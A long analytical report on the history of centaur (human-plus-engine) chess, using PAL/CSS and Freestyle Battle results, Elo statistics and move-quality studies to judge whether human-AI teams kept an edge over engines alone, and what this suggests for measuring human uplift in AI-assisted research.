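# Centaur chess and the disappearing advantage of human-computer teams: what it predicts for AI research

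## What is compared when a human and a machine work together

In centaur chess, a human and a chess program play as partners, and the human makes the final decision on every move. Competitions began in 1998. For some years the partnerships beat the best programs playing alone, but their advantage shrank until tournament results no longer showed one. People often cite this history when forecasting the future of skilled work. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the present state of software engineering a "centaur phase" and thinks it may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. Does the chess record help predict how long that phase will last, and when researchers who work with AI will lose their advantage over AI working alone?

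The claim that humans with AI do better is incomplete unless we state what they do better than. Most of the confusion about centaur chess, and much of the confusion about AI in research, comes from leaving out this comparison.

### Engines, centaurs and two kinds of competition

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. It searches a branching tree made up of the moves available in the current position, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on. In most positions no computer can search the tree to the end of the game, so the engine stops at some depth and gives each position there a numerical score based on things like the balance of pieces and the safety of the kings. It then plays the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. More time or faster hardware lets it search deeper, so the same program can play at quite different strengths on different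 computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the strongest engines today, such as Stockfish, are far stronger than Deep Blue.

A year after that defeat, Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each human player may consult an engine during the game. *Freestyle chess* followed a few years later with almost no restrictions. Any mix of humans and engines could enter, including a grandmaster with a laptop, a group of friends running several programs, or an engine with nobody at the board. Humans prepare an engine-only entrant before the game, for instance by choosing its hardware and opening moves, and it then plays automatically. A *centaur* is one or more humans who work with one or more engines and make the final choice of each move. Freestyle became famous in 2005, when two amateurs won a large tournament.

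In advanced chess both players have an engine and no engine plays unaided, so the result shows which human made better use of one. Freestyle tournaments admitted both centaurs and engines playing alone, so only freestyle results bear directly on whether the human added anything. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) add that Kasparov designed advanced chess so that the engine would extend one player's own analysis, whereas a freestyle team coordinates several engines and people who keep separate roles. In their view, researchers must look at the games, rather than rely on a definition, to find out whether advanced chess players ever thought jointly with their engines or went on deciding alone and used the computer to check the details.

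### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the difference *d* between two players' ratings gives the score that the first should average against the second:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. With a 400-point lead, the expected score is about 91%. The international chess federation, FIDE, takes its expected scores from a table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation. After a game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between actual and expected score. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), the change is ten times that gap for a player who has reached 2400, so such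 a player loses 1.4 points by drawing with an opponent rated 100 points lower.

An expected score of 64% might mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. The formula gives the same result for both, which matters at the top level, where draws are common. Small leads are also hard to distinguish from luck in a single tournament. A lead of ten rating points amounts to an expected score of 51.4%, which is only 1.4 points above an even score in 100 games.

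Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players who produced them. A centaur rated 2700 on a list of centaurs and a grandmaster rated 2700 by FIDE earned their ratings against different opponents. Testing whether centaurs are stronger than engines requires games between them, or at least a shared set of opponents, and comparable hardware. If the hardware differs, an advantage from a faster computer could be mistaken for a contribution by the human.

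### Augmentation and synergy

Three results have to be known before anyone can say what a partnership is worth: how well the human does alone, how well the machine does alone, and how well they do together. Ciancarini and Pareschi write these as P(H), P(A) and P(H+A), where P is performance on one agreed measure. Two different gains follow from them:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

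*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. Augmentation is positive when the human does better with the machine than without it, while synergy is positive only when the team does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. According to the paper, people discussing the promise of human-AI teams usually have synergy in mind, since without it they would use whichever member was better.

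A team can easily have the first without the second. Suppose one player plays the same opponents over 100 games, first alone and then with each of three increasingly strong engines. The figures are invented.

| | Human alone | Engine alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engine | 40 | 50 | 62 | +22 | +12 |
| Second engine | 40 | 70 | 73 | +33 | +3 |
| Third engine | 40 | 85 | 83 | +43 | −2 |

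Each new engine helps the player more than the one before, and the third adds 43 points to the player's score. Yet the third engine would score two points more by itself than it does with the player. The player may not notice this, because players normally compare working with the engine to working without it and seldom see how the engine would have done alone.

Researchers rarely test whether humans and AI complement each other. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed work from 2023 to 2026 that used chess to study strategic reasoning and sorted it into 84 "study families", each containing the published versions of one piece of research. Only seven families evaluated whether humans and AI complement each other, and none of those seven was among the 28 that involved large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Ciancarini and Pareschi acknowledge that their categories lumped augmentation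 and synergy together, and they propose separating the two. They did not have a second person independently code the whole collection, so the exact counts are open to dispute, but a recount would probably still find few such evaluations.

The idea of synergy does not always apply. In one experiment that Ciancarini and Pareschi discuss, four elite grandmasters performed better after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. This is augmentation, but it can't be tested for synergy, because the outcome was human learning and there is no comparable figure for how much the program would have learned from itself. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation may also be the right thing to measure for jobs that a machine cannot be allowed to do alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

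### Why not just play the engine's move?

It seems that a centaur should never do worse than its engine, which would rule out the bottom row of the table. The human sees the engine's preferred move before choosing, and a human with nothing to add can play that move every time. The team will then play exactly as the engine would have played alone.

This deference argument is sound as a claim about what is possible, provided that the team and the lone engine have the same program, hardware and time. The team can always copy the engine's moves, so its best policy cannot be worse than copying. But a tournament measures the policy that people actually followed. Even when the argument holds, a human who copies every move leaves the team's score equal to the engine's, with zero synergy, so the argument is no evidence of a human contribution.

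In practice, a team can play worse than its engine would alone, partly because the human takes time to act. An engine-only entrant can send its move as soon as the search ends, while a human has to read the analysis, compare the options and enter a choice within the same time allowance. This delay matters little in a game that lasts for days, but it may matter a good deal in one that lasts an hour. A human who sets the engine to examine a favourite idea also takes computing time away from the line the engine would have examined by itself. Operators can make mistakes too, such as entering the wrong move or leaving the engine to analyse a position that is no longer on the board. However, an attentive operator may save a game that an unattended engine would lose by crashing.

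Mistaken overrides, in which the human replaces the machine's choice with a worse one, are the deeper problem. Overriding can hurt the team's results even when the human is right more often than wrong. Suppose a player overrides the engine ten times and improves on its move in six. If each good override gains one unit and each bad one loses three, the player gains six units and loses twelve, for a net loss of six. This imbalance should be expected with a strong engine, because when its move is already close to the best available, a replacement can be only slightly better but much worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention under these conditions an "asymmetric error channel", because the chances to improve the move dwindle while the chances to spoil it remain. They apply this only to the choice of individual moves, and think the human may still be useful in selecting tools, setting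 objectives or handling exceptions.

The same thing happens outside chess, even where people could easily defer to the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and the people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's prediction before answering were right 69% of the time, four points lower than if they had always agreed with it. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. If so, people's decisions to override the AI would be least reliable where it is strongest.

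Centaur players may be better at this than volunteers in a laboratory. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that most of them neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Studies with that feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, though the finding is tentative. A serious freestyle player gets feedback after every game and can then replay each override with an engine.

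Deferring to the machine only some of the time creates its own difficulty. KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*, an interview with a Cornell computer scientist, discusses the concern that a brilliant machine partner may make decisions people do not understand or leave them with tasks they cannot finish. A chess player who follows an engine into a sharp position and then takes over may have this problem, because each of the engine's moves was good on the assumption that an engine would play the next one.

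### Autonomous score, uplift and crossover

Judging AI in research requires the same three results, but current measurements mostly supply only one or two of them. An *autonomous score* is what an AI system achieves on a task with no human help during the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports such scores for public models. *Uplift* is the gain in a researcher's output or speed from working with AI rather than without it. The *crossover*, which the opening question is about, is the point at which synergy, measured against the AI, falls to zero. After it, adding a human no longer improves on the AI working alone.

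An autonomous score gives P(A) but not the team's performance. In a companion to the hotel-review experiment, people classified pictures of birds. The AI alone was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81%, and people with the AI reached 90%. So with identical autonomous scores, adding a human lowered accuracy by four points in the hotel task and raised it by seventeen in the bird task. A rising autonomous score shows that the AI is becoming a stronger competitor to the team, but the team may be improving too, since it has the same AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about tests of AI working alone, which is that the results may show that automated research is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

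Uplift is another name for augmentation, so it leaves out how the machine performs alone. In the invented table, it nearly doubles while synergy disappears. A laboratory whose researchers report larger gains from every new model could be approaching the crossover or already past it, and the reports would look much the same. Some studies of uplift also leave out the unaided human. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either a newer or an older model, and those with the newer one reached the same performance about 1.8 times as fast. This is a useful way to compare two models as assistants, but it was not designed to show what either model would have done alone.

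Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes a notation that makes the missing comparison explicit. The team's performance is f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The human alone is f(0, L) and the AI alone is f(K, 0). The Lab uses "uplift" both for what the AI adds to the human and for what the human adds to the AI, but this report uses it only for the first. The crossover depends on the second, f(K, L) − f(K, 0), and arrives when no amount of human time makes that difference positive. Because K is the same in both terms, a team can't gain an advantage from a bigger computer. A harsher test would take the money that would have paid for the human and spend it on more computing for the AI, and the crossover would then come earlier.

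There need not be a single date when human-computer teams lose their advantage over the machine alone. A beginner may stop adding anything to an engine years before a grandmaster does. Chan and colleagues recommend trials that compare humans, AI and teams on the same research tasks. They warn that the gaps will vary with people's expertise and the choice of task, since ambiguous, long-running problems tend to favour the team and well-defined ones the AI alone. In chess, at least, the task is fixed, and freestyle tournaments set centaurs directly against engines.

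## 1998 to 2008: human-engine teams win, and engines alone begin to qualify

The first advanced chess match took place in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each with a PC beside the board, and the match ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He attributed the difference to the computers, which caught both players' tactical mistakes and so removed his advantage in calculation. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either player and his PC were stronger together than the PC was by itself.

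The missing comparison came from eight online freestyle tournaments that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored between 2005 and 2008. The German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* organised them on Playchess, the server of the chess software company ChessBase, and players know them as the PAL/CSS tournaments. In the first, 48 entrants from twenty countries played a qualifier, and the best eleven joined titled players and strong computer teams in an eight-round main event with 43 entrants. The top eight then played knockout matches of four games each. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, and the winner received $10,000.

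Most people expected Hydra, the PAL Group's chess supercomputer, to win. Its team entered two versions. Zor_champ ran on 16 processors with no human involvement, and Ares01 ran on 32 with some human help. Neither reached the knockout. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), Ares01 came 16th with 4 points out of 8 and Zor_champ 24th with 3½. The Hydra team said it had installed the 32-processor version two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

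One engine qualified for the quarter-finals on its own. Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server running commercial programs, scored 5 out of 8 and survived a tie-break, then lost its quarter-final to Tank1, a team of grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and a computer. In one of their games, the engine made a pawn move that left its bishop stuck behind its own pawns. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until, more than twenty moves later, the bishop was nearly useless and he could win the ending. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) suggested that only a human could have planned so far ahead, and concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess player on the planet. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, but the article identified only two entrants that had played unattended, and one of them reached the quarter-finals.

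Four days later a team with no titled players won the tournament. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire playing as ZackS, had already won the qualifier and the main event. They beat Kosyrev in the semi-final and the young Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that Dobrov had help from a colleague rated above 2600. Cramton's US Chess Federation rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400, so both were ordinary club players. Some spectators had suspected that Kasparov was behind the team.

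### How ZackS chose its moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three home computers (a 64-bit AMD machine and two Dell Pentiums), none with more than 512 megabytes of memory. The AMD usually ran Fritz 8, the faster Dell ran Shredder 8 and the slower one Junior 7. All three engines were commercial programs, and the players relied mainly on Shredder and Fritz. They also had a database of past games and endgame tablebases, which list the perfect move in every position with only a few pieces left.

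For each move they first listed a few candidates, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience of similar positions and from moves the engines agreed on. Stephen then analysed some of the lines and Cramton the rest. When either found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the different engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.

This procedure helped with the *horizon effect*, a weakness the pair knew well. An engine can miss a threat that lies one or two moves beyond the depth of its search. Playing a promising line forward and starting a new search from the resulting position lets the engine search further, but only along that line, so the method depends on choosing the right lines. The players said they also knew how each engine judged particular types of position, so they could discount evaluations they had reason to distrust.

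They did much of their work before the games. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games with engines on Playchess, and the pair stuck to a few openings they had tested there. As White they usually began by advancing the king's pawn. In the third game of the final, Dobrov went into a variation Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games, and ZackS followed this preparation until move 17. By White's 16th move, ZackS had gained two minutes on the clock from the bonus for each move, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. Opening preparation like this can also help an engine-only entrant.

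Their decision at move 23 of the same game depended on human judgment. White was a pawn ahead, with the queen deep in Black's position. Almost every engine they consulted ranked the pawn move h3 first. Cramton and Stephen thought that Black's only sensible plan was to advance his centre pawns, and that bringing the white queen back to e3 would force him to misplace his own queen before he could do so. They played 23.Qe3, Dobrov moved his queen, and they played h3 on move 24, so they had delayed the engines' choice by only one move. White won on move 58.

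The two amateurs won after overruling nearly unanimous engines, but the game doesn't show that they won because of this override. Stephen thought that Black might already have been lost, for practical purposes, five moves before it. Yet around move 27, a few moves after the override, Fritz 8 evaluated Black's position as slightly better. That evaluation may have been wrong, or the humans may have lost part of their advantage.

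Cramton and Stephen said their main weakness was very complex positions, which they had too little time to resolve. In the quarter-final against Rentner2 (International Master Jörg Blauert with a computer), they spent a long time considering a knight sacrifice, chose a different continuation, and soon had a position that was nearly lost, or perhaps already lost. In the next game they had good winning chances, but they argued about how to continue and missed the best move.

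### Did process beat strength and hardware?

ZackS, the team of two amateurs, finished well ahead of both Hydra machines in the main event. ChessBase wrote that it had left them "in its wake", referring to the standings. Popular retellings sometimes say the amateurs beat Hydra, but ChessBase's reports give no pairings for the main event's eight rounds, so they don't show whether ZackS played Hydra there. The two did not meet in the knockout, where ZackS played Rentner2, Tank1 and Dobrov, because both Hydra machines had already been eliminated.

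In his 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a general formula from the result: weak players with a machine and a "better process" outperform a powerful computer playing by itself. He found it even more striking that they also outperform strong players who have a machine but organise the work less well. If he was right, how people organise their work with a machine can matter more than their own ability or the machine's power.

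The 2005 final is weak evidence for such a general claim. ZackS won it 2½–1½, with one win and three draws, so a single game decided the title. If two equal teams drew half their games on average, a given team would win a four-game match by at least one point about 36% of the time. The earlier stages are better evidence, because ZackS scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6½ out of 8 in the main event, finishing a point ahead of second place both times.

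The claim that the winners had a better process is also hard to test. ChessBase noted that most of the other quarter-finalists did not want to reveal their methods. We don't know how Dobrov and his colleague divided their work, so we can only infer that their process was inferior from the fact that they lost. By that reasoning, any winner would have had the better process, so no result could count against the claim.

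Later results allow a fairer test. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the tournaments and reported on most of them, published a list of freestyle ratings in July 2007 in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). ZackS ranked 33rd, with a rating of 2616 from 65 games, so the team was good but no longer exceptional. However, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) marks six entrants in the June 2007 qualifier as grandmasters, and five of them had lower freestyle ratings than ZackS. This fits the first half of Kasparov's claim, that skill at working with engines could make up for an enormous gap in chess strength.

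The evidence on hardware is weaker. Nickel (2006), in *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, quoted Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician who became one of the most successful centaurs despite a modest FIDE rating of 2163. Nielsen had reached the final on an average computer, but firmly believed he would have had little chance there without a faster machine another competitor lent him. He thought a team needed to avoid weakness in hardware, openings, chess understanding or practice with engines. His view fits the eight tournaments better than Kasparov's formula does.

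### The eight tournaments

| Tournament | Winner | Type of winner | Notable engine-only results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2005 | ZackS (Cramton and Stephen) | Centaur | Dieb Fritz reached the quarter-finals; one Hydra came 24th |
| March–April 2006 | Zor_champ | Hydra, with an unclear human role | Four engines among the eight finalists; Rybka alone came third |
| June–July 2006 | Rajlich | Centaur | None reported |
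| September–October 2006 | Xakru (Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek) | Centaur | Nebula won the qualifier and shared third in the final with Jazzled, also an engine |
| March 2007 | Flying Saucers (Dagh Nielsen) | Centaur | Two qualified, but reportedly switched to centaur play for the final |
| June 2007 | Rajlich | Centaur | Mission Control won the qualifier and came sixth in the final |
| September 2007 | Anson Williams's team | Centaur | None reported; there was no separate final |
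| April 2008 | Ultima (Eros Riccio) | Centaur | None reported |

Shoresh (2024) summarises these years as a time when centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The list of winners supports that, with one possible exception. Zor_champ won in April 2006, but an unattended Hydra had played under that name the year before, so the 2006 winner may also have been Hydra playing alone.

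Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, called the winner a "team" that was "driven by" Hydra, but described the third-placed Rybka as playing "unassisted". In June 2007 he wrote that people would be watching to see whether an engine-only player could become champion "for the first time", so he evidently did not count Zor_champ as engine-only. Hydra most likely supplied most or all of the play and people had some part in it, though the reports do not say whether they ever changed a move. The result therefore should not be counted as a win for either human-engine teams or engines alone. It still makes it hard to accept, as a general description, Kasparov's remark that Hydra was "no match" for a strong human with a weak laptop.

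Vasik Rajlich, an International Master and the programmer of Rybka, teamed up with his engine and came second in that tournament. Rybka playing alone, with a different operator, came third. Comparing the two results could show how much Rajlich added, but Nickel did not report the hardware or the size of the gap. The organisers had given each player only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. They planned to restore the longer time limit for the next tournament so that humans could play "a more constructive role" against pure engines. The centaurs' later victories therefore came under conditions that the organisers had chosen partly to help them.

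Rajlich won that next tournament with the help of his future wife, the International Master Iweta Radziewicz, and the grandmaster Michal Krasenkow. Two of the finalists had machines that could run eight threads at once, but Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, thought the humans' positional ideas had decided the games. The autumn tournament left more doubt about how much the humans contributed. Nielsen observed that pure engines had made up 30–50% of the preliminary field but only two of the ten finalists, and took this as a sign that the highest level still required something extra. Yet those two engines, Nebula and Jazzled, each scored 5 out of 9, half a point above the average for the final. Nickel pointed out that Nebula would have tied the winner on points if it had won its last game, which it lost.

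The best centaurs used methods that an unattended engine did not. Nielsen ran two copies of Rybka. One searched the single best line as deeply as possible on the fast computer, while the other compared two to four alternatives so he could see whether the position allowed any real choice. Nickel used just one engine and explained why in *Freestyle Chess* (2007). He thought it more useful to know which lines that engine neglected and which positions it misjudged than to get a second opinion from another program.

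A game from the March 2007 qualifier shows how this knowledge could help. The position seemed headed for a draw, but Nielsen knew that engines often misjudged king-and-pawn endings that were still many moves away. He looked for one and found a rook check that led to the exchange of all the remaining queens and rooks and left him with a winning pawn ending. None of the engines he later tested identified the check as strong within a reasonable time. Nielsen could play it only because his opponent chose the wrong way to seek a draw.

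Nielsen won the final. Nickel reported that the two players who had qualified with engines alone switched to centaur play for the final because they expected the other finalists to prepare opening traps against an automatic engine.

### June 2007: an engine wins the qualifier

The sixth tournament came closest in the series to a contest between human-engine teams and engines playing alone. It drew 112 participants from 30 countries, and about half let their engines play automatically, which Nickel thought was probably a record. Mission Control, which Sujay Jagannathan operated from England, was Rybka running by itself on 32 processors. It won five games, drew three and took first place with 6½ points out of 8, half a point ahead of the next four.

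Nickel marked five of the ten qualifiers as engine-only. Engines made up about half the entries, so this is roughly what we should expect if human involvement made no difference to the chance of qualifying. In the autumn of 2006, engines had still won fewer places than their share of the entries would suggest. But ten places are too few to measure a trend, and the two kinds of entrant had different hardware.

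The table's labels were also imprecise. Nickel later explained that Flyingfatman, one of the five "engine-only" qualifiers, had switched to centaur play for the last day. Klosterfrau, marked as a centaur, had found time to play no more than two of the eight games that way. Many participants evidently chose between the two styles based on their opponent or how much free time they had that weekend.

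Ten players met in the final three weeks later, and each played all the others once. Rajlich won with 6 points out of 9, and Mission Control came sixth with 4. Its first-round loss to Flyingfatman shows why the final was harder for a machine. Nick Carlin, who led the Flyingfatman team, chose a sharp, heavily analysed opening and on move 21 played a fairly new move that was missing from Mission Control's prepared library. Mission Control kept moving quickly when it should have searched for longer. Three moves later Carlin, playing White, made a quiet bishop move that prepared a rook sacrifice. The attack worked only because of another sacrifice that would have come on move 30, too far ahead for the engine to find while it could still have defended. By the time its search reached that second sacrifice, the game was lost, and it resigned on move 26.

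Surprise had helped Mission Control in the qualifier. Nickel, who faced it in the fifth round, could not tell whether he was playing an engine or a centaur. By the final, everyone knew it was an engine and could prepare for it. An automatic engine with a fixed library of openings is unusually easy to prepare for, and part of the centaurs' advantage probably came from exploiting this rather than from finding better moves in general.

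Nickel's table of results allows a rough estimate of the centaurs' advantage. The four qualifiers that had run as engines throughout the preliminary scored 8½ points in 24 games against the other six finalists, or 35%, a deficit of about 100 Elo points. This assumes that all four continued to play automatically, which Nickel confirmed only for Mission Control. Klosterfrau is also hard to classify, because its player took part as a centaur in just two of the nine games. It still shared second place, partly, Nickel thought, because of a strong opening library. If we count Klosterfrau as an engine, the engines' score against the remaining five finalists rises to 40%.

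Mission Control's combined record was stronger than its sixth place suggests. Its freestyle rating was 2716 after 17 games, while Rajlich's was 2740 after 62. Rajlich's 24-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 53%. So an engine with nobody choosing its moves was rated nearly as high as the most successful centaur team, although it needed 32 processors.

As draws became more common, any remaining difference became harder to see. ChessBase reported that 55% of games in the April 2008 qualifier were drawn, compared with about 50% in earlier qualifiers at the same time limit. The share was usually higher in finals, at between 60% and 75% in the four played from July 2006 to June 2007. ChessBase suggested that stronger hardware and software might explain the increase in 2008. But the share of games that ended within 30 moves had also risen, from 10% to 20%, and most of these were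 draws. Some players may have been accepting draws when they thought half a point would be enough to qualify. Two teams drew in the last round and missed the final on a tie-break.

### Were the moves better?

Tournament standings depend on pairings and luck, but researchers can also compare freestyle teams with engines by having a stronger engine grade every move. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan did this in University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He had first used the engine Rybka 3 to grade the moves, but many freestyle teams had relied on earlier versions of Rybka, so it might have favoured moves that its predecessors had suggested. Regan therefore repeated the study in 2013 with Stockfish 4, which had existed only in an ancestral form when the freestyle games took place.

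He had 850 performances from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments, each with at least 100 moves. For comparison he took 425 performances from international computer competitions of the same years and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another. He compared them in three ways:

- *Move-matching* is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's first choice.
- *Raw error* is the average amount by which the chosen move is worse than Stockfish's choice, in units of a pawn.
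- *Scaled error* is the same average after an adjustment that gives a mistake less weight when one side is already well ahead.

Freestyle made up half of the collection, so it should have held about half of the top places if the quality of play was equal. On move-matching, it held 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On raw and scaled error, it held slightly less than half. Whether centaurs played better than engines therefore seems to depend on how we define good play.

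Different time limits explain part of the disagreement. Regan traced the weaker results on error to the CEGT engines, which did much better on those two measures than the engines in other competitions. The CEGT engines had two hours for the first 40 moves, while most freestyle players had one hour plus 15 seconds a move for the whole game. A freestyle team can look average in a comparison that includes engines with far more time and still have outplayed an engine under the team's own time limit.

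The other part comes from the positions. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) found that freestyle teams steered games into more forcing positions, where only one move avoids a serious loss. Competent players and Stockfish will both usually find that move, so the matching rate rises without any extra skill. Move-matching, the measure on which the centaurs looked best, is also the one that most favors their style. To measure the effect, the researchers calculated how often a hypothetical player rated 3050 would match the judge's first choice. The rate was 65.0% in positions from three freestyle finals but only 59.5% in positions from CEGT games. Because the player's strength was held constant, the 5.5-point difference comes from the positions alone.

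Regan and colleagues also used a model that converts the quality of moves into a rating, allowing for the difficulty of the positions. The freestyle finalists of 2007 and 2008 rated 3106 and the CEGT engines 2985, a lead of 121 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 67%. But the engines had played much longer games, and when the researchers ignored everything after move 60, the ratings became 3112 and 3056. The lead fell to 56 points, or an expected score of 58%. It was still more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

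Even so, we can't treat those 56 points as the value of a human. The CEGT programs each ran on one processor core, whereas many freestyle finalists had several fast computers. The sample included the June 2007 final, and therefore games by Mission Control and other entrants that had qualified without human help. The ratings again relied on Rybka 3, which brings back the possible bias that had led Regan to repeat his earlier study. On the other hand, the CEGT engines had more time, which may hide some of the centaurs' advantage. The most cautious reading is that the best freestyle teams of 2007 and 2008 played somewhat better chess than engines on ordinary computers, for reasons that included people, hardware and preparation in unknown proportions.

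Regan and colleagues rated the leading engines of a November 2013 tournament, which had played without human help, in the same way. Their rating was 3083, or 3096 with the cutoff at move 60, and the margins of error overlapped with those of the freestyle finalists. Five years of engine development had closed the gap. Regan and colleagues noted that nobody had held a freestyle tournament of comparable level and prize money during those five years, so centaurs could not show whether they had also improved until a new competition began in February 2014.

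## 2014 to 2026: the advantage becomes too small to detect

The new competition was the Freestyle Battle 2014, which ran on the InfinityChess server from 4 February to 11 April. Like the PAL Group, its sponsor came from Abu Dhabi, and Arno Nickel directed it. Thirty invited players from freestyle, computer and correspondence chess played each other once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. The prizes totalled $20,000.

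In each round, entrants could play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that sixteen of the thirty entrants always played as centaurs. Another nine usually did, but left an engine to play when they had other obligations. Three mostly used engines alone, and two always did.

Nickel also published a running score between centaurs and engines. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led 53½–42½, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses in 96 games. This was only an interim score, though people often quote it as evidence that human-engine teams were still stronger than engines in 2014. The Week in Chess' *Freestyle Battle 2014 (Games)* (2014) gives the final standings but no final score between centaurs and engines. Anson Williams's team Intagrand won with 20½ points out of 29, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala.

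### Forty rating points, plus or minus forty-three

The centaurs scored 53½ of a possible 96 points, or 55.7%, which corresponds to a lead of 40 Elo points. The individual results had a standard deviation of 0.305 of a point, so the standard error of the average over 96 games, a measure of how far luck could have moved it, is 0.305/√96, or about 0.031. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, from 49.6% to 61.8%, or from −3 to +84 Elo points.

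The interval barely includes zero. The decisive games lead to the same conclusion. They split 24–13, and 37 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs may have had no advantage, or one nearly as large as the roughly 100 points of the June 2007 final. The interval probably understates the uncertainty somewhat, because the calculation treats the games as independent, but the same few entrants played many of them.

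The centaurs also had White, which moves first and usually scores better, in 54 of the 96 games.

| | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs with White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaurs with Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

Giving the two colours equal weight lowers the centaurs' score to 54.4%. Their lead falls to 31 Elo points, with an interval from about −9 to +72.

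The results by colour can't show whether the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening. Nickel thought it did, and that it almost vanished when they gained nothing there, because 20 of their 24 wins came with White. But the engines also did much better with White, scoring 56% with White and 35% with Black. The centaurs scored 65% and 44%, so they outscored the engines by nine percentage points with each colour. The two gaps have to be equal, because whatever the centaurs fail to score with one colour goes to the engines with the other. An advantage that had nothing to do with openings would have produced the same pattern.

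Individual games are better evidence about preparation. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) includes a game that Alcala won against Akhtar, whose engine played automatically. Another centaur had already beaten Akhtar in the same opening, so Alcala prepared to repeat the plan. On his third move he advanced a pawn to lock the center, because he thought engines usually misunderstood the resulting positions. Akhtar departed from the earlier game on move 15, but the plan still worked. Alcala gave up a pawn on one side of the board, spent nearly thirty moves arranging his pieces, and then broke through on the other side. Mission Control had lost its first game in the 2007 final to the same kind of preparation.

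The centaurs' entire lead came from games against engines other than Cryptic, a private program that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with at least 16 processor cores. The centaurs won 4, drew 22 and lost 4 of their 30 games against Cryptic, and scored 58% in the 66 games against other engines. Thirty games are too few to prove that Cryptic was harder to beat than the others.

In one game a centaur missed a win because he trusted his engines. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against William Fuller, could have given check with his queen on move 34 and continued his attack. Several engines rated the check as no better than a draw, so he traded queens and drew. Fuller ran Komodo during the three and a half minutes he waited for the move, and noticed that the check was strong. It wins through a quiet rook sacrifice that pays off only about ten moves later. When Nickel tested the position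 on a four-core machine, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, Komodo took about seven, and Houdini took eighty to show the first hint of it. A human could still have gained half a point in 2014 by doubting an evaluation, although running a different program for a few more minutes would have worked as well.

Accidents decided other games. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014), Juan Molina, a Spanish entrant who competes as Ozymandias, listed five games in which a mishap had clearly changed the result and ten more in which it may have. Some players clicked on the wrong square or entered the wrong move, which in one game allowed immediate checkmate. Engine bugs spoiled other games. After correcting for these mishaps, Molina found that the first two finishers were only 20 to 30 Elo points ahead of the third. Mouse slips don't reflect chess judgment, but they are a disadvantage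 of having a person enter the moves. Whether to count them depends on whether one wants to measure how well centaurs choose moves or how well they score.

### A grandmaster and an old engine against Stockfish

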